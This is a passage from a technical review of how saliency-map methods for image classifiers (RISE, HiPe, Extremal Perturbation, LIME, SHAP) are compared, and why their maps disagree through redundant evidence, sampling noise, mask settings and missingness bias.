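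Top-k overlap is the share of the highest-scoring regions that two maps have in common. The top 40% of each map is two regions, and the maps share none of them, so the overlap is 0. The top 60% is three regions, and the maps share the tines and the plate, so the overlap is 0.67. Two random selections of k% of an image share k% of their pixels on average, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.4 and 0.6. The maps therefore agree less than chance at 40% and slightly more than chance at 60%, which is a reason to report the overlap at several values of k.

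In real photographs, objects tend to be near the centre, so two methods that favour the centre will overlap more than chance even if neither reflects the network. Comparing one method's map with the other method's maps of different photographs gives a more realistic baseline than chance. *CASE* (2025) instead compares a single method's maps for the network's top two classes on the same image, where high overlap can be a bad sign because it suggests that the method ignores the class.

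Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that two regions share by the total area they cover. For the top 60% in the example, the maps share two regions and cover four, so the IoU is 0.5. When both regions are the same size, an overlap of o gives an IoU of o / (2 − o). An overlap of 0.10 is therefore an IoU of about 0.05, so overlap and IoU figures are comparable only after conversion.

Cosine similarity multiplies the two maps value by value, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the maps' Euclidean norms. For maps A and B it is 1.5012 / 1.5084 = 0.995, which looks like near-perfect agreement.

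Structural similarity (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. *Enhancing Vision Transformer Explainability Using Artificial Astrocytes* (2025) uses it to compare heat maps with human annotations, with the formula

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂))

Here μ is a map's mean, σ² its variance and σ₁₂ the covariance of the two maps. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by nearly zero. Software usually applies the formula in small windows and averages the results. With a single window and the usual constants for values between 0 and 1 (0.0001 and 0.0009), maps A and B get an SSIM of 0.21, compared with −0.05 without the constants. The maps vary so little that much of their apparent similarity comes from the constants.

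Rescaling both maps to run from 0 to 1 leaves the rank correlation and the overlaps unchanged, but it lowers the cosine from 0.995 to 0.61 and the SSIM from 0.21 to −0.04. Anyone who reports cosine or SSIM therefore needs to state how they scaled the maps. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) notes that Pearson correlation ignores scale and offset. Pearson correlation therefore avoids this problem, but it also cannot reveal that a map is nearly flat.

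Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose values are all positive and vary little within each map. For two unrelated maps with the same mean and standard deviation, it is roughly 1 / (1 + (standard deviation / mean)²). If the standard deviation is a fifth of the mean, unrelated maps have a cosine similarity of about 0.96.

Angelakis found almost exactly this when comparing a network's built-in explanation maps before and after replacing all its weights with random ones. Across 28 images, the mean cosine was 0.963, but the rank correlation was −0.163 and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, where about 0.10 is expected by chance. Judged by cosine alone, the maps would seem not to depend on what the network had learned, but the other two measures show that the highlights had moved. The RISE maps in the same test had a cosine of 0.999 and an overlap of 0.096, so they were probably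 almost flat.

### How much maps disagree in practice

Krishna and colleagues turned what the data scientists told them into six measures. Four of them look at the top k features:

- Feature agreement is the top-k overlap described above.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts it only if both methods say it pushes the score in the same direction.
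- Signed rank agreement requires both the same position and the same direction.

The other two are Spearman correlation over a chosen set of features and pairwise rank agreement, which is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. For the top three regions of maps A and B, feature agreement is 0.67 but rank agreement is 0, because neither shared region has the same rank in both maps. Pairwise rank agreement over all five regions is 0.6. The sign measures are of little use for HiPe because it records only drops in the score.

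On photographs, agreement between maps depended heavily on which methods were compared and whether the units were segments or pixels. Krishna and colleagues explained a ResNet-18 with LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, using the outlines of labelled objects as segments. The two methods had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. They also compared gradient methods pixel by pixel. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, had a rank correlation of 0.001 with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Sarpong and Commey attribute a median below 0.5 to this work, but that figure doesn't show how widely the results varied.

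Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the units may explain the contrast, but the methods changed along with the units, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Object outlines also divide a photograph into few segments, which gives the methods few ways to disagree. Averaging the gradient maps over the same segments and correlating them again would test the explanation.

Rafferty and colleagues found much less agreement in their mammogram study, even between methods that all hide parts of the image. They explained a classifier of benign and malignant tumours that was right on 96% of its 56 test images. On average, LIME and RISE shared 28% of their top pixels, LIME and SHAP 25%, and RISE and SHAP 22%. All three shared only 9%. Overlap on individual images ranged from none, between RISE and SHAP, to 52%, between LIME and RISE.

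These percentages are hard to judge without a chance level, which depends on how much of each mammogram the six LIME segments covered. An overlap of 25% would be no better than chance if the segments covered a quarter of the image, but five times chance if they covered 5%. The ranking of the pairs also depends on the measure. LIME and RISE shared the most top pixels, but their rank correlation (Kendall's tau) over the whole image was only 0.004. LIME and SHAP reached 0.154, perhaps because both score whole segments.

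An accurate network can rely on the wrong evidence, so Rafferty and colleagues aren't justified in assuming that the low agreement and the high accuracy together point to a fault in the explanation methods. On some mammograms with irregular breast shapes, all three methods highlighted the background. The network may have used the background there, but a shared reaction to hidden segments could have the same effect.

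In *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a pilot study on blood smears, pairs of maps from Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP had a mean IoU of 0.58 and a mean rank correlation of 0.52. If the regions were the same size, that IoU means they overlapped by about 73%, far more than in the mammogram study. But the images were crops from the smears, which may leave less room for the maps to differ. Even so, in one crop Grad-CAM highlighted a staining artefact at the edge, LIME highlighted the body of the parasite, and SHAP highlighted no particular region.

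Chapagai and colleagues found that which methods agree can depend on the network. They compared methods by how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. For a convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed well (rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.79), while LIME agreed less with either. For a vision transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately (0.51 to 0.62), and Grad-CAM was the outlier. Because the comparison reduces each map to one number, two methods could agree perfectly even if their maps highlighted opposite lungs.

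The lowest agreement in these recent studies is between two perturbation methods. Angelakis compared RISE with patch-by-patch occlusion on 1,200 predictions and found a mean rank correlation of 0.011. However, Angelakis ran RISE with only 128 masks to score 196 patches, while Petsiuk and colleagues used thousands of masks, so much of the disagreement could be random noise.

### Deciding whether a disagreement matters

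Sarpong and Commey propose a four-step protocol for such cases:

1. Check that both methods explain the same score and use the same units.
2. Compare what each method means by a missing feature, including the fill.
3. Run each method with a much larger computing budget, to see how far its map is from the result it approximates.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the methods match on all these points.

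Comparing RISE with occlusion would require more masks to pass the third step. Comparing RISE with Extremal Perturbation would fail at the second step even if both used the same logit and fill, because RISE averages over images with random parts hidden, while Extremal Perturbation looks for the single best mask.

The protocol follows from a weaker form of Sarpong and Commey's principle that a disagreement is informative about the network only to the extent that the methods share these choices. They are right to warn against treating every difference as a fault, but taken literally the principle is too strong. If both maps are correct by their own definitions, the difference between them can still reveal something about the network, for instance that an image contains redundant evidence.

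## When both maps are right: average effects, sufficient regions and redundant evidence

Two correct maps of one photograph can differ because their methods measure different things. RISE averages scores over random masks. Extremal Perturbation looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high (preservation) or whose removal destroys it (deletion). Occlusion and HiPe hide one place at a time. If every part of an image adds a fixed amount to the score, these methods all rank the parts in the same order. The rankings differ when some parts can replace each other, or when some parts affect the score only in combination.

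### An image of four cells

Suppose an image is divided into four equal cells, A to D, and only A and B affect the score. One network outputs a score of 1 if A or B is visible and 0 otherwise, as when a photograph shows two forks and either is enough for "fork". Another outputs 1 only if both are visible, as when the score requires both the handle and the tines of a single fork.

Suppose RISE keeps each cell with probability 0.5. In the first case, every mask that keeps A or B scores 1, so A and B each get 1. A mask that keeps C scores 1 unless it hides both A and B, which happens a quarter of the time, so C gets 0.75. In the second case, a mask that keeps A scores 1 only if it also keeps B, so A gets 0.5. C gets 0.25, the chance that a mask keeps both A and B.

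| | A or B is enough | A and B are both needed |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | A and B: 1; C and D: 0.75 | A and B: 0.5; C and D: 0.25 |
| Preservation | Either A or B, arbitrarily | A and B |
| Deletion | A and B | Either A or B, arbitrarily |
| Occlusion, one cell at a time | 0 everywhere | A and B: a drop of 1; C and D: 0 |

When either cell alone is enough, the preservation map might highlight only A while the occlusion map is blank. Both maps are correct, because A is sufficient and hiding either cell leaves the other visible.

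RISE highlights A and B in both cases, with a gap of 0.25 between them and the background. A third network, which adds 0.5 to the score for each of the two cells, produces the same gap. The three RISE maps differ only in their background level (0.75, 0.25 and 0.5), and min-max scaling removes that difference, so the scaled maps are identical.

### How redundant evidence flattens a RISE map

The gap shrinks as the number of redundant objects grows. Suppose an image holds k objects, any one of which is enough for a score of 1, and each mask keeps each object with probability p, independently of the others. A pixel on one of the objects gets a RISE value of 1. A background pixel gets the chance that at least one object is visible, 1 − (1 − p)^k. The contrast between them is

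1 − [1 − (1 − p)^k] = (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.5, the contrast is 0.5 for one object, 0.25 for two and about 0.03 for five. A photograph of five sheep could therefore produce an almost flat RISE map for "sheep" even if the network recognises all five. At p = 0.1, the contrast for five objects is 0.59, because most masks that leave any sheep visible leave only one.

A low p does not always help, though. If the network needs all k parts at once, each part gets p^(k−1), the background gets p^k, and the contrast is p^(k−1) × (1 − p). For five parts, the contrast is 0.03 at p = 0.5 but only 0.00009 at p = 0.1. It is highest at p = 0.8, where it reaches 0.08. It may therefore be worth running RISE at both a low and a high keep probability. A highlight that appears only at low p suggests redundant evidence, while one that appears only at high p suggests parts that the network needs together.

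The formula treats each object as either fully visible or fully hidden. Real masks often leave part of a large object visible, and if that part is enough for the network, the contrast will be even smaller.

### Interactions between parts of an image

Two parts of an image interact if the effect of hiding one depends on whether the other is visible. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that HiPe can miss such interactions because it hides only one place at a time. In their example, hiding a microwave and an oven together might change the prediction by more than the sum of the two separate changes. They say that RISE can capture this with enough masks, and that Extremal Perturbation will capture any combination if it runs long enough.

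In the four-cell image, both maps are right only in a limited sense. When either A or B is enough, RISE highlights both cells, but its map does not show that they are substitutes. The preservation version of Extremal Perturbation returns only one of them, however long it runs, while the deletion version returns both.

HiPe also does somewhat better than Cooper and colleagues suggest when the redundant parts are close together. In a 224 by 224 image, its first blocks are 56 pixels wide. If one block covers both parts, HiPe records the drop in score, but its later, smaller blocks hide only one part at a time and add nothing, so the pair appears as a coarse patch. When both parts are needed, HiPe overstates their effect, because hiding either one removes the whole score and HiPe counts that loss twice.

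*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) formally defines disagreement in a way that fits these cases. The definition compares explanations of the same kind of quantity, such as the influence of single features on one prediction. Two such explanations disagree if and only if they differ because of their masking (what replaces the hidden features) or their treatment of interactions. Differences caused by sampling noise or a failed search do not count.

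Herbinger and colleagues then prove that if two methods in their framework use the same masking, the difference between their values for a feature is a weighted sum of the interactions that involve it. For cells A and B, the interaction is

I = f(A and B visible) − f(only A visible) − f(only B visible) + f(neither visible)

This gives −1 when either cell alone is enough (1 − 1 − 1 + 0), 1 when both are needed (1 − 0 − 0 + 0), and 0 when each adds 0.5 (1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0).

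The framework distinguishes three ways to measure a feature's influence:

- The pure effect is the change in score when the feature appears in an otherwise hidden image.
- The full effect is the change when it disappears from an otherwise complete image, which is what single-cell occlusion measures.
- The partial effect is the Shapley value, the average that SHAP estimates.

When either cell is enough, the pure, partial and full effects of cell A are 1, 0.5 and 0. When both cells are needed, they are 0, 0.5 and 1. When each cell adds 0.5 regardless of the other, all three are 0.5. In every case, the full effect minus the pure effect equals the interaction.

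RISE is not one of the methods in the framework, but its contrast in the four-cell image has a similar form:

contrast = (1 − p) × (pure effect of A + p × I)

The keep probability therefore determines how much weight the interaction gets. Extremal Perturbation has no such formula, because it picks the best region instead of averaging over many.

### How common several sufficient regions are

Photographs like the goldfinch with its three sufficient regions are not rare. Shitole and colleagues divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49 patches and looked for sets of patches that gave a VGG network at least 90% of its original confidence. A set counted only if no smaller set inside it also reached 90%. In their widest search, they started from the 15 patches ranked highest by a saliency map, added more patches, and kept the 15 best sets at each step.

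About 80% of the images had a sufficient region of at most ten patches, or roughly 20% of the image. When Shitole and colleagues took the top patches from Grad-CAM or from I-GOS, a method that optimises a mask, ten patches were sufficient for only about 50% of the images. The brightest parts of a heat map are therefore not always the smallest sufficient region.

Their counts of separate regions are harder to use because two of their tables conflict. One gives an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions per image, with two as the most common number. In the other, 79% of images have one region, 15% have two, 2% have three and 1% have four, which would put the average near 1.2. Even in the second table, 18% of images have at least two separate regions, or 31% if two regions can share one patch.

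The true share could be higher, since narrower searches found fewer regions and an even wider one might find more. It could also be lower, because Shitole and colleagues set the hidden patches to zero, and a search through many such images may find some that score well by accident. More images had a small sufficient region when they blurred the hidden patches instead, so the choice of fill affected the result.

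Real images can also fall between the two simple cases. Shitole and colleagues show a seashore that the network labelled "shopping cart", apparently because a fence on the coast looks like one. The network's confidence was 52% with only the fence visible. Adding the fence's reflection raised it to over 83%, though the reflection was not enough on its own.

Shitole and colleagues display this kind of structure in a structured attention graph, which starts from up to three sufficient regions and shows how the confidence changes as patches are removed from each. They gave 60 students ten questions about which of two partly hidden images the network would score higher. Students with the graphs got 8.6 right on average, compared with 5.4 for those with I-GOS maps and 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM maps. Guessing would give 5. A later account of the work, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations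 of Image Classifiers*, adds that both kinds of heat map lowered accuracy slightly, though not significantly, compared with no explanation, and suggests that they led people to focus on a single explanation.

The task suits the graphs, which show the network's confidence on other partly hidden versions of the same image. In a follow-up with 40 more students, those who saw only the sufficient regions scored significantly lower than those who had seen the whole graph.

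Redundant evidence can also look like instability. *DECAF* (You, 2026) gradually reveals two versions of an image that differ in one feature and records the difference in score at each stage. If the difference is negligible once both images are fully visible, the method classes any earlier difference as "fragility". In the four-cell image where A or B is enough, removing A changes the score by 1 while B is still hidden but makes no difference at the end, so the method would class this redundancy as fragility.

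The paper warns that the measure does not identify the cause of fragility, so an effect of masking the images could count too. On ImageNet-9, a set of photographs with interchangeable backgrounds, changing only how the images were revealed raised the total response by nearly 80% and more than quadrupled the fragility. Responses that matched the final difference barely changed. This matters for RISE because, when evidence is redundant, its contrast comes entirely from images in which the other sources are hidden.

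### What the impossibility theorems cover

Sarpong and Commey call disagreement between methods "mathematically unavoidable", arguing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. They cite *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), but its main theorem is narrower. It concerns what a user can infer from one map and covers only methods that are both complete and linear.

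A method is complete if its values for all features add up to the output on the image minus the average output on a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, for any network that is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions.

The theorem imagines a user who wants to use such a map to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds to small changes in a feature. One hypothesis might be that the output stays constant, and the other that it rises. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the networks that fit the hypothesis. For any rule that relies only on the map,

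specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves equality, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem assumes that the baseline extends beyond the image's immediate neighbourhood and that the possible networks include certain simple piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

An image of one pixel shows why. Its brightness is 0.8 and the baseline is black, so completeness forces the pixel's attribution to be f(0.8) − f(0). If f is flat around 0.8 but much lower at 0, the pixel gets a high attribution even though small changes in its brightness don't affect f. If f rises steeply through 0.8 but has the same value at 0.8 and 0, the pixel gets an attribution of 0 even though small changes in its brightness affect f strongly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can always reshape f farther from the image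 to produce any desired attribution, without changing how f behaves near the image.

The theorem does not cover RISE. RISE is linear in the class score, because the map for the sum of two scores is the sum of their maps. But it is not linear in the theorem's sense, because its value for A also includes the average contribution of the other cells. RISE is also not complete. When A or B is enough, its four values add up to 3.5, while the score changes by 1 between the full image and the hidden one. Subtracting the background and dividing by 1 − p would make RISE linear in the theorem's sense, but still not complete. With three redundant objects and p = 0.5, each would get 0.25, for a total of 0.75 instead of 1.

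Extremal Perturbation is neither complete nor linear. Its mask values sum to the chosen area regardless of the score, and whether a cell enters the mask depends on which other cells compete with it.

A method that falls outside the theorem may still be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues list RISE, Meaningful Perturbation and structured attention graphs among the methods that work better in practice on many tasks, but say that a mathematical account of when they are reliable "has remained elusive". RISE has a provable limit because its map depends only on the scores of the masked copies. Two networks that give all of those copies the same scores get the same map, even if only one of them would change its answer when someone recoloured the black sheep.

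Other papers report similar negative results. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that giving each feature its own value fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that giving values to groups can succeed. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down the network's possible predictions on other inputs. They prove that gradients are uninformative if the network could be any differentiable function, but become informative if its slopes and curvature are known to be small. Their results are for tabular data and do not cover RISE, Extremal Perturbation or HiPe.

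Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and measuring the answer directly. For example, a test of whether a network reacts to small changes in a ten-pixel watermark would need about 20,000 runs to detect more than 90% of real reactions with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly. Checking whether two regions are each sufficient takes far fewer runs.

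### Checking whether rival regions are each sufficient

The check compares the preservation and deletion versions of Extremal Perturbation:

1. Run both versions with the same class score and fill.
2. Repeat the preservation search from several random starting masks. Rerunning the published method unchanged is no test, because its starting mask is fixed. Another option is to blur the first region permanently and search the rest of the image.
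3. Show the network each region with everything else hidden, and record the score. The 90% threshold that Shitole and colleagues used is a reasonable standard.
4. Hide each region with everything else visible, then hide all of them together.

The evidence is redundant if two separate regions each pass the third step, and the score stays high when only one is hidden but drops sharply when both are. A preservation map and an occlusion map of that image can then differ without either being wrong. A region that fails the third step is not sufficient, and the search that produced it may have stopped at a poor mask.

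The deletion region should overlap every sufficient region. If it missed one, that region would still be visible and should keep the score high. This assumes that revealing more of an image never lowers the score, which isn't true for the porcupine photograph from Fong and colleagues.

The same reasoning applies to the fork photograph, where HiPe highlighted the fork and Extremal Perturbation did not. If hiding only the fork lowers the score a lot, a region without the fork should not be able to reach the original score, so redundant evidence would not explain why Extremal Perturbation left the fork out. If the score drops only a little, the network has enough evidence elsewhere, and both maps may be right. The colours in a scaled HiPe map do not show the size of the drop, but running the network once with the fork hidden does.

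## Disagreement caused by settings: sampling noise, mask size and fill

The same method can also produce different maps of the same image when its settings change. A RISE map can change with the random seed, grid size or fill, and Extremal Perturbation and HiPe have their own settings. A difference between a RISE map and a HiPe map is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much each map changes when only its settings do.

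### How often repeated RISE runs agree

Brunke, Agrawal and George ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs (*Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, 2021). Each run used 32,768 new masks, about four times as many as Petsiuk and colleagues used, with the usual 7 by 7 grid and keep probability of 0.5. They counted a photograph as converged if no two of its maps were more than 2,000 apart in Euclidean distance between pixel values, and only 389 photographs met that threshold.

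That share depends heavily on the limit. Brunke and colleagues chose 2,000 because the histogram of distances peaked there, so many photographs lay close to it and a slightly looser limit would have let many more pass. The maps were probably rescaled before they were compared, because raw RISE values lie between 0 and about 1, and two maps of 224 by 224 pixels could then be at most about 224 apart. If the new range was 0 to 255, a distance of 2,000 is a typical difference of 9 levels per pixel, or 3.5% of the range. Stretching a nearly flat map to that range also stretches its noise, so some of the 611 failures may be flat maps whose raw values hardly changed between runs.

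Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE three times and called it robust to the choice of masks. Its pointing-game accuracy with a ResNet-50 on one photograph collection averaged 88.94%, with a standard deviation of 0.61. But each run's accuracy is averaged over thousands of maps, so it can stay the same while individual maps change. They acknowledge that sampling sometimes makes a map noisy, especially when the photograph contains objects of different sizes.

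### Where the noise comes from

RISE divides each pixel's total by N × p, where N is the number of masks and p is the keep probability. This is the number of masks that should keep the pixel on average. The actual number varies by chance, and a pixel that more masks happen to keep gets a higher value. Suppose a network gives every masked image the same score, c, and every mask value is 0 or 1. If K(u) masks keep pixel u, its value in the map is

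S(u) = c × K(u) / (N × p)

K(u) behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p, so its standard deviation is √(N × p × (1 − p)). The standard deviation of the map value is therefore

c × √(N × p × (1 − p)) / (N × p) = c × √((1 − p) / (p × N))

At p = 0.5, the noise is about 0.032c for 1,000 masks, 0.011c for 8,000 and 0.0055c for 32,768. Halving it takes four times as many masks.

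Real RISE masks produce less noise than this because enlarging the grid blends neighbouring cells, and the blended values vary less than zeros and ones. Blending cuts the variance, averaged over all positions in a cell, to 4/9 of its unblended value and the noise to two thirds, or about 0.0075c for 8,000 masks. It also makes the noise harder to distinguish from real highlights, because neighbouring pixels share the same cells and the noise therefore forms smooth patches about as wide as a cell.

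The patches can be large enough to mislead. The highest and lowest of 49 random values, one for each grid cell, typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart. So if the network scores every masked image 0.9, the RISE map will have a range of about 0.03 even though no pixel matters. Min-max scaling will then turn its highest patch bright red.

Dividing a pixel's total by the sum of the mask values it received, instead of by N × p, removes this noise. If every score is c, the result is then exactly c at every pixel. Some noise remains when the scores vary, because each pixel still gets a different random sample of masked images.

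### Why the goldfish needed a lower keep probability

One photograph whose maps failed to converge shows several goldfish. At a keep probability (p) of 0.5, its three maps still differed widely, even with 32,768 masks. At p = 0.1 they converged, but only as the number of masks approached the maximum. Brunke and colleagues also tried five keep probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 with four grids of 5 to 11 cells per side, and the maps for this photograph did not converge in any combination with p at 0.5 or above.

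When half the picture is visible (p = 0.5), at least one goldfish almost always is too, which is probably why the score stays high whichever mask RISE draws. The formula for redundant evidence, (1 − p)^k, gives five fish a contrast of 0.03 at p = 0.5 and 0.59 at p = 0.1. With 32,768 masks of zeros and ones, the noise is about 0.0055 at p = 0.5 and 0.011 at p = 0.1, including the effect of varying scores. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.1 doubles the noise but raises the contrast from about 6 times the noise to about 54 times. With eight fish, the contrast at p = 0.5 would be 0.004, which is less than the noise.

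A low keep probability p is a poor default, however, because it weakens the map when the network's output depends on several parts at once. Sakowicz also points out that small cells at low p seldom leave a whole feature visible in any one mask.

### Checking a map with repeated runs

These steps show whether sampling noise could explain a disagreement between RISE and another method:

1. Run RISE three times with different random seeds and the same settings. In TorchRay, this means changing the fixed seed.
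2. Compare the RISE maps with each other, using the measure that compared the two methods. If two RISE runs share 40% of their top pixels and RISE shares 35% with HiPe, noise could account for most of the disagreement.
3. Compare the raw range of each map with the noise. A range of 0.03 at an average score of 0.9 is no more than chance would produce with 8,000 masks.
4. Use four times as many masks. Differences caused by noise should shrink by about half.
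5. If the runs still disagree, try a lower and a higher keep probability.

The noise can also be estimated without extra runs of the network if the score of every masked image is saved. The 8,000 masks are split into two random halves, and a map is made from each. Half the difference between the two maps has the same standard deviation as the noise in the full map.

Agreement between runs rules out only sampling noise, because all the runs share the same grid, keep probability and fill. HiPe uses no randomness, so it passes this check whether or not its map is faithful. For Extremal Perturbation, the equivalent check is to start the search from different masks.

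### Is the fork too small?

Cooper and colleagues suspect that the fork was too small for RISE and Extremal Perturbation, and they state this more firmly in their conclusion. However, they report no runs with other settings to test it. Nobody else appears to have published such a test on this photograph.

HiPe's success gives some reason to doubt the explanation, at least for RISE. HiPe's first blocks are about a quarter of the image wide, whereas a RISE cell is about a seventh. If hiding one of those blocks was enough to reveal the fork's importance, a mask does not have to be as small as the fork to detect it.

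A coarse grid should blur a small object rather than erase it. If the whole object fits inside one RISE cell and the score depends on it, the map should still have a highlight there, about as wide as the cell. Cooper and colleagues ran a simpler test, replacing the network with a sum of all pixel values and using images of 256 by 256 pixels with a blurred bright spot either 4 or 32 pixels across. They judged the HiPe maps better than the RISE maps for both spots. A RISE cell is about 37 pixels wide in these images, wider than either spot, so blurring could explain both results.

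The amount of the image each method hides may matter more. HiPe never hides more than about a sixteenth of the image at once, while RISE hides about half. If the network recognises this fork only when the plate and table are also visible, most RISE masks will hide part of that context or the fork itself, and the fork will barely stand out in the RISE map. A higher keep probability would then make it stand out more.

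Extremal Perturbation needs a different explanation. In a 224 by 224 image, a 5% mask covers about 2,509 pixels, roughly a 50 by 50 square. If the fork covers fewer pixels, the mask can include all of it, unless the smoothness setting prevents a narrow enough shape. If the mask leaves the fork out, that suggests either that some other region kept the score at least as high or that the search stopped at a poor mask.

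A sweep of the settings could separate these explanations:

- For RISE, use grids of 4, 7, 14 and 28 cells per side, which give cells of 56, 32, 16 and 8 pixels.
- Repeat the RISE sweep with keep probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95.
- For Extremal Perturbation, use areas of 1, 2.5, 5, 10 and 20%, and make the mask's discs smaller for the smaller areas.
- For HiPe, stop after the first round and check whether the coarse map already marks the fork.

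At each setting, the difference between the average map value on the fork and the average outside it can be compared with the noise. If the fork stands out from the noise only with finer grids or smaller masks, Cooper and colleagues are probably right. If it stands out on the usual grid at a higher keep probability, missing context is the more likely cause. If it never stands out, the fill is the next setting to change.

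Finer grids need more masks. Sakowicz found that maps from grids with fewer than 6 cells per side settle quickly but lose detail, and that about 300 masks are usually enough for a coarse grid. With more than 12 cells per side, the maps were noisy unless RISE used over 10,000 masks. A sweep over cell sizes with a fixed number of masks would therefore mix the effect of cell size with noise.

There is no reliable rule for choosing the grid size from the size of the object. Brunke and colleagues tried grids of 3, 4, 5 and 7 cells per side on two photographs of dogs. The finer grids produced separate peaks on the individual dogs, but as the number of cells grew, the distance between repeated runs increased for one photograph and decreased for the other. They found no sign that the best grid size depended on the object's size, although they show too few examples to rule it out.

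### How the fill can move a highlight

Brunke and colleagues also varied the fill in RISE, using black, mid-grey, white, the dataset's average colour and a blurred copy of the photograph. They used 16,384 masks for each map. In one photograph, changing the fill changed how many people the map highlighted. In another, the highlight moved from a bird's left wing to its feet.

They left out photographs on which repeated runs disagreed, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain why the highlight moved. But they show only four photographs and don't count how often it moved, so the maps show that changing the fill can move a highlight, but not how common this is.

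For the network that adds up pixel values, two fills can give different maps that are both correct. If HiPe fills a block covering the bright spot with black, the sum drops and the map marks the spot. If it fills each block with the block's own average colour, as it usually does, the map is blank because the average preserves the sum. Cooper and colleagues must therefore have used a fill other than the block average in their test with the bright spots.

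On real photographs, filling with the local average scored only about 1% better in the pointing game than filling with zero or blur. The three fills therefore put the peak on the labelled object about equally often, but their maps may still differ.

### When the network responds to the mask

A fill can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may label "balloon" because of its outline. The "balloon" score would rise even if nothing inside the oval looked like a balloon. They raise this as a problem for tests that reveal an image piece by piece, but it can also affect perturbation methods. A map for "balloon" made from such images could highlight whatever the oval contained.

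"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" recommends starting insertion tests from a blurred image to avoid sharp edges around the added pieces. RISE masks fade at the edges for a similar reason, but the network can still respond to the pattern of plain, soft-edged patches they create.

Jain and colleagues call this kind of distortion missingness bias. Besides the black squares that changed the model's prediction from flatworm to crossword puzzle, they tried the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, with much the same results. Blur reduced the bias but did not remove it. The main object was often still recognisable after they had blurred the whole image, so blurring a region does not fully hide what was there.

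The bias appeared with square patches of every size tested, from 14 to 56 pixels, but was weaker with very large ones. With a quarter of the image blacked out, most of the ResNet-50's labels no longer had much to do with the picture. RISE hides about half of the image, but its bias may be smaller because its cells have soft edges and are larger than the 16-pixel patches in that test.

Jain and colleagues ran LIME on 10,000 photographs, using eight different colours to fill the hidden patches. For the ResNet-50, the patches ranked most important under two different colours overlapped little more than two random selections would. Part of this disagreement could be sampling noise, since LIME estimated scores for 196 patches from 1,000 masked copies of each photograph. Running LIME twice with the same colour but different masks would show how much. The vision transformer's maps agreed perfectly,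 but only because the hidden patches were removed from its input instead of being filled with a colour.

This kind of bias creates a false highlight only when its effect depends on where the mask falls. If masking lowers the "fork" score by the same amount everywhere, the whole RISE map gets darker but the ranking of its pixels stays the same. A black patch, however, stands out on a white plate and hardly shows on a dark cloth, so a black fill could make the plate look important, and a white fill could do the same for the cloth.

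RISE already collects the data needed to check for this problem. One can list the labels that the network assigns most often to the masked images. If the network labels many masked copies of a dinner table as "maze" or "carton", it is probably responding to the masks.

### Can a correction remove the bias?

Retraining the ResNet-50 on partly hidden images greatly reduced the bias. However, the new map explains the retrained network, which may rely on different evidence from the original. Leaving patches out of a vision transformer's input avoids retraining, but this doesn't work for a convolutional network.

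Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a cheaper correction called MCal. They treat the bias as a distortion of the final scores that a simple formula can undo. If z is the list of logits for a masked image, MCal replaces it with

Wz + b

where W is a table of weights and b a list of offsets, one for each class. MCal chooses W and b so that the corrected label of each masked image matches the network's label for the original image as often as possible. The network itself stays unchanged.

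Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on medical images, text and tables. They measured bias by how much masking shifted the overall frequencies of the predicted classes. MCal consistently reduced this bias and often did better than retraining or changing the network's design, although retraining worked best on brain scans. On those scans, LIME and SHAP also picked out regions that better preserved the original prediction on their own.

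These results don't show that MCal puts highlights in the right place. It learns to recover the original label even when a mask has hidden the tumour, so it may cancel some drops in the score that should appear in the map. MCal can also change the ranking of pixels in an exact RISE map built on logits, because it mixes the logits of different classes. Scaling each class's logit separately by a positive factor and adding a constant would leave that ranking unchanged.

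MCal is also much easier to fit for a medical classifier with a few classes than for ImageNet. With 1,000 classes, W and b contain 1,001,000 numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that fitting so many can lead to overfitting. They suggest a simpler W for such cases.

Their brain-scan network also shows that choosing a vision transformer is not enough. Covering irrelevant patches with black changed its correct "tumor" label to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. Jain and colleagues recommend leaving the patches out, and the brain-scan researchers also found that this works better than blackening them.

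### Which settings matter most for RISE

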